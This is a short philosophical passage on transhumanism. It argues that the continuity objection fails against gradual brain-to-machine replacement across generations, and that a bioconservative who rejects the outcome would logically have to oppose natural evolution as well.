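The appeal to continuity is also no argument against converting humans into machines slowly enough. If each generation of a family replaced slightly more of the brain with electronics, every child would have loving parents who closely resembled it, and after several hundred generations the children would be machines.

A bioconservative can object to this because he has a fixed standard and the family no longer meets it. But over a million years, evolution would also move people away from that standard. If he objects only to deliberate change, he is defending the absence of a plan more than human nature. If he objects to the result, he would have to prevent evolution too, perhaps by screening every embryo and correcting those that had drifted. That would require more control over human reproduction than most transhumanists have proposed.
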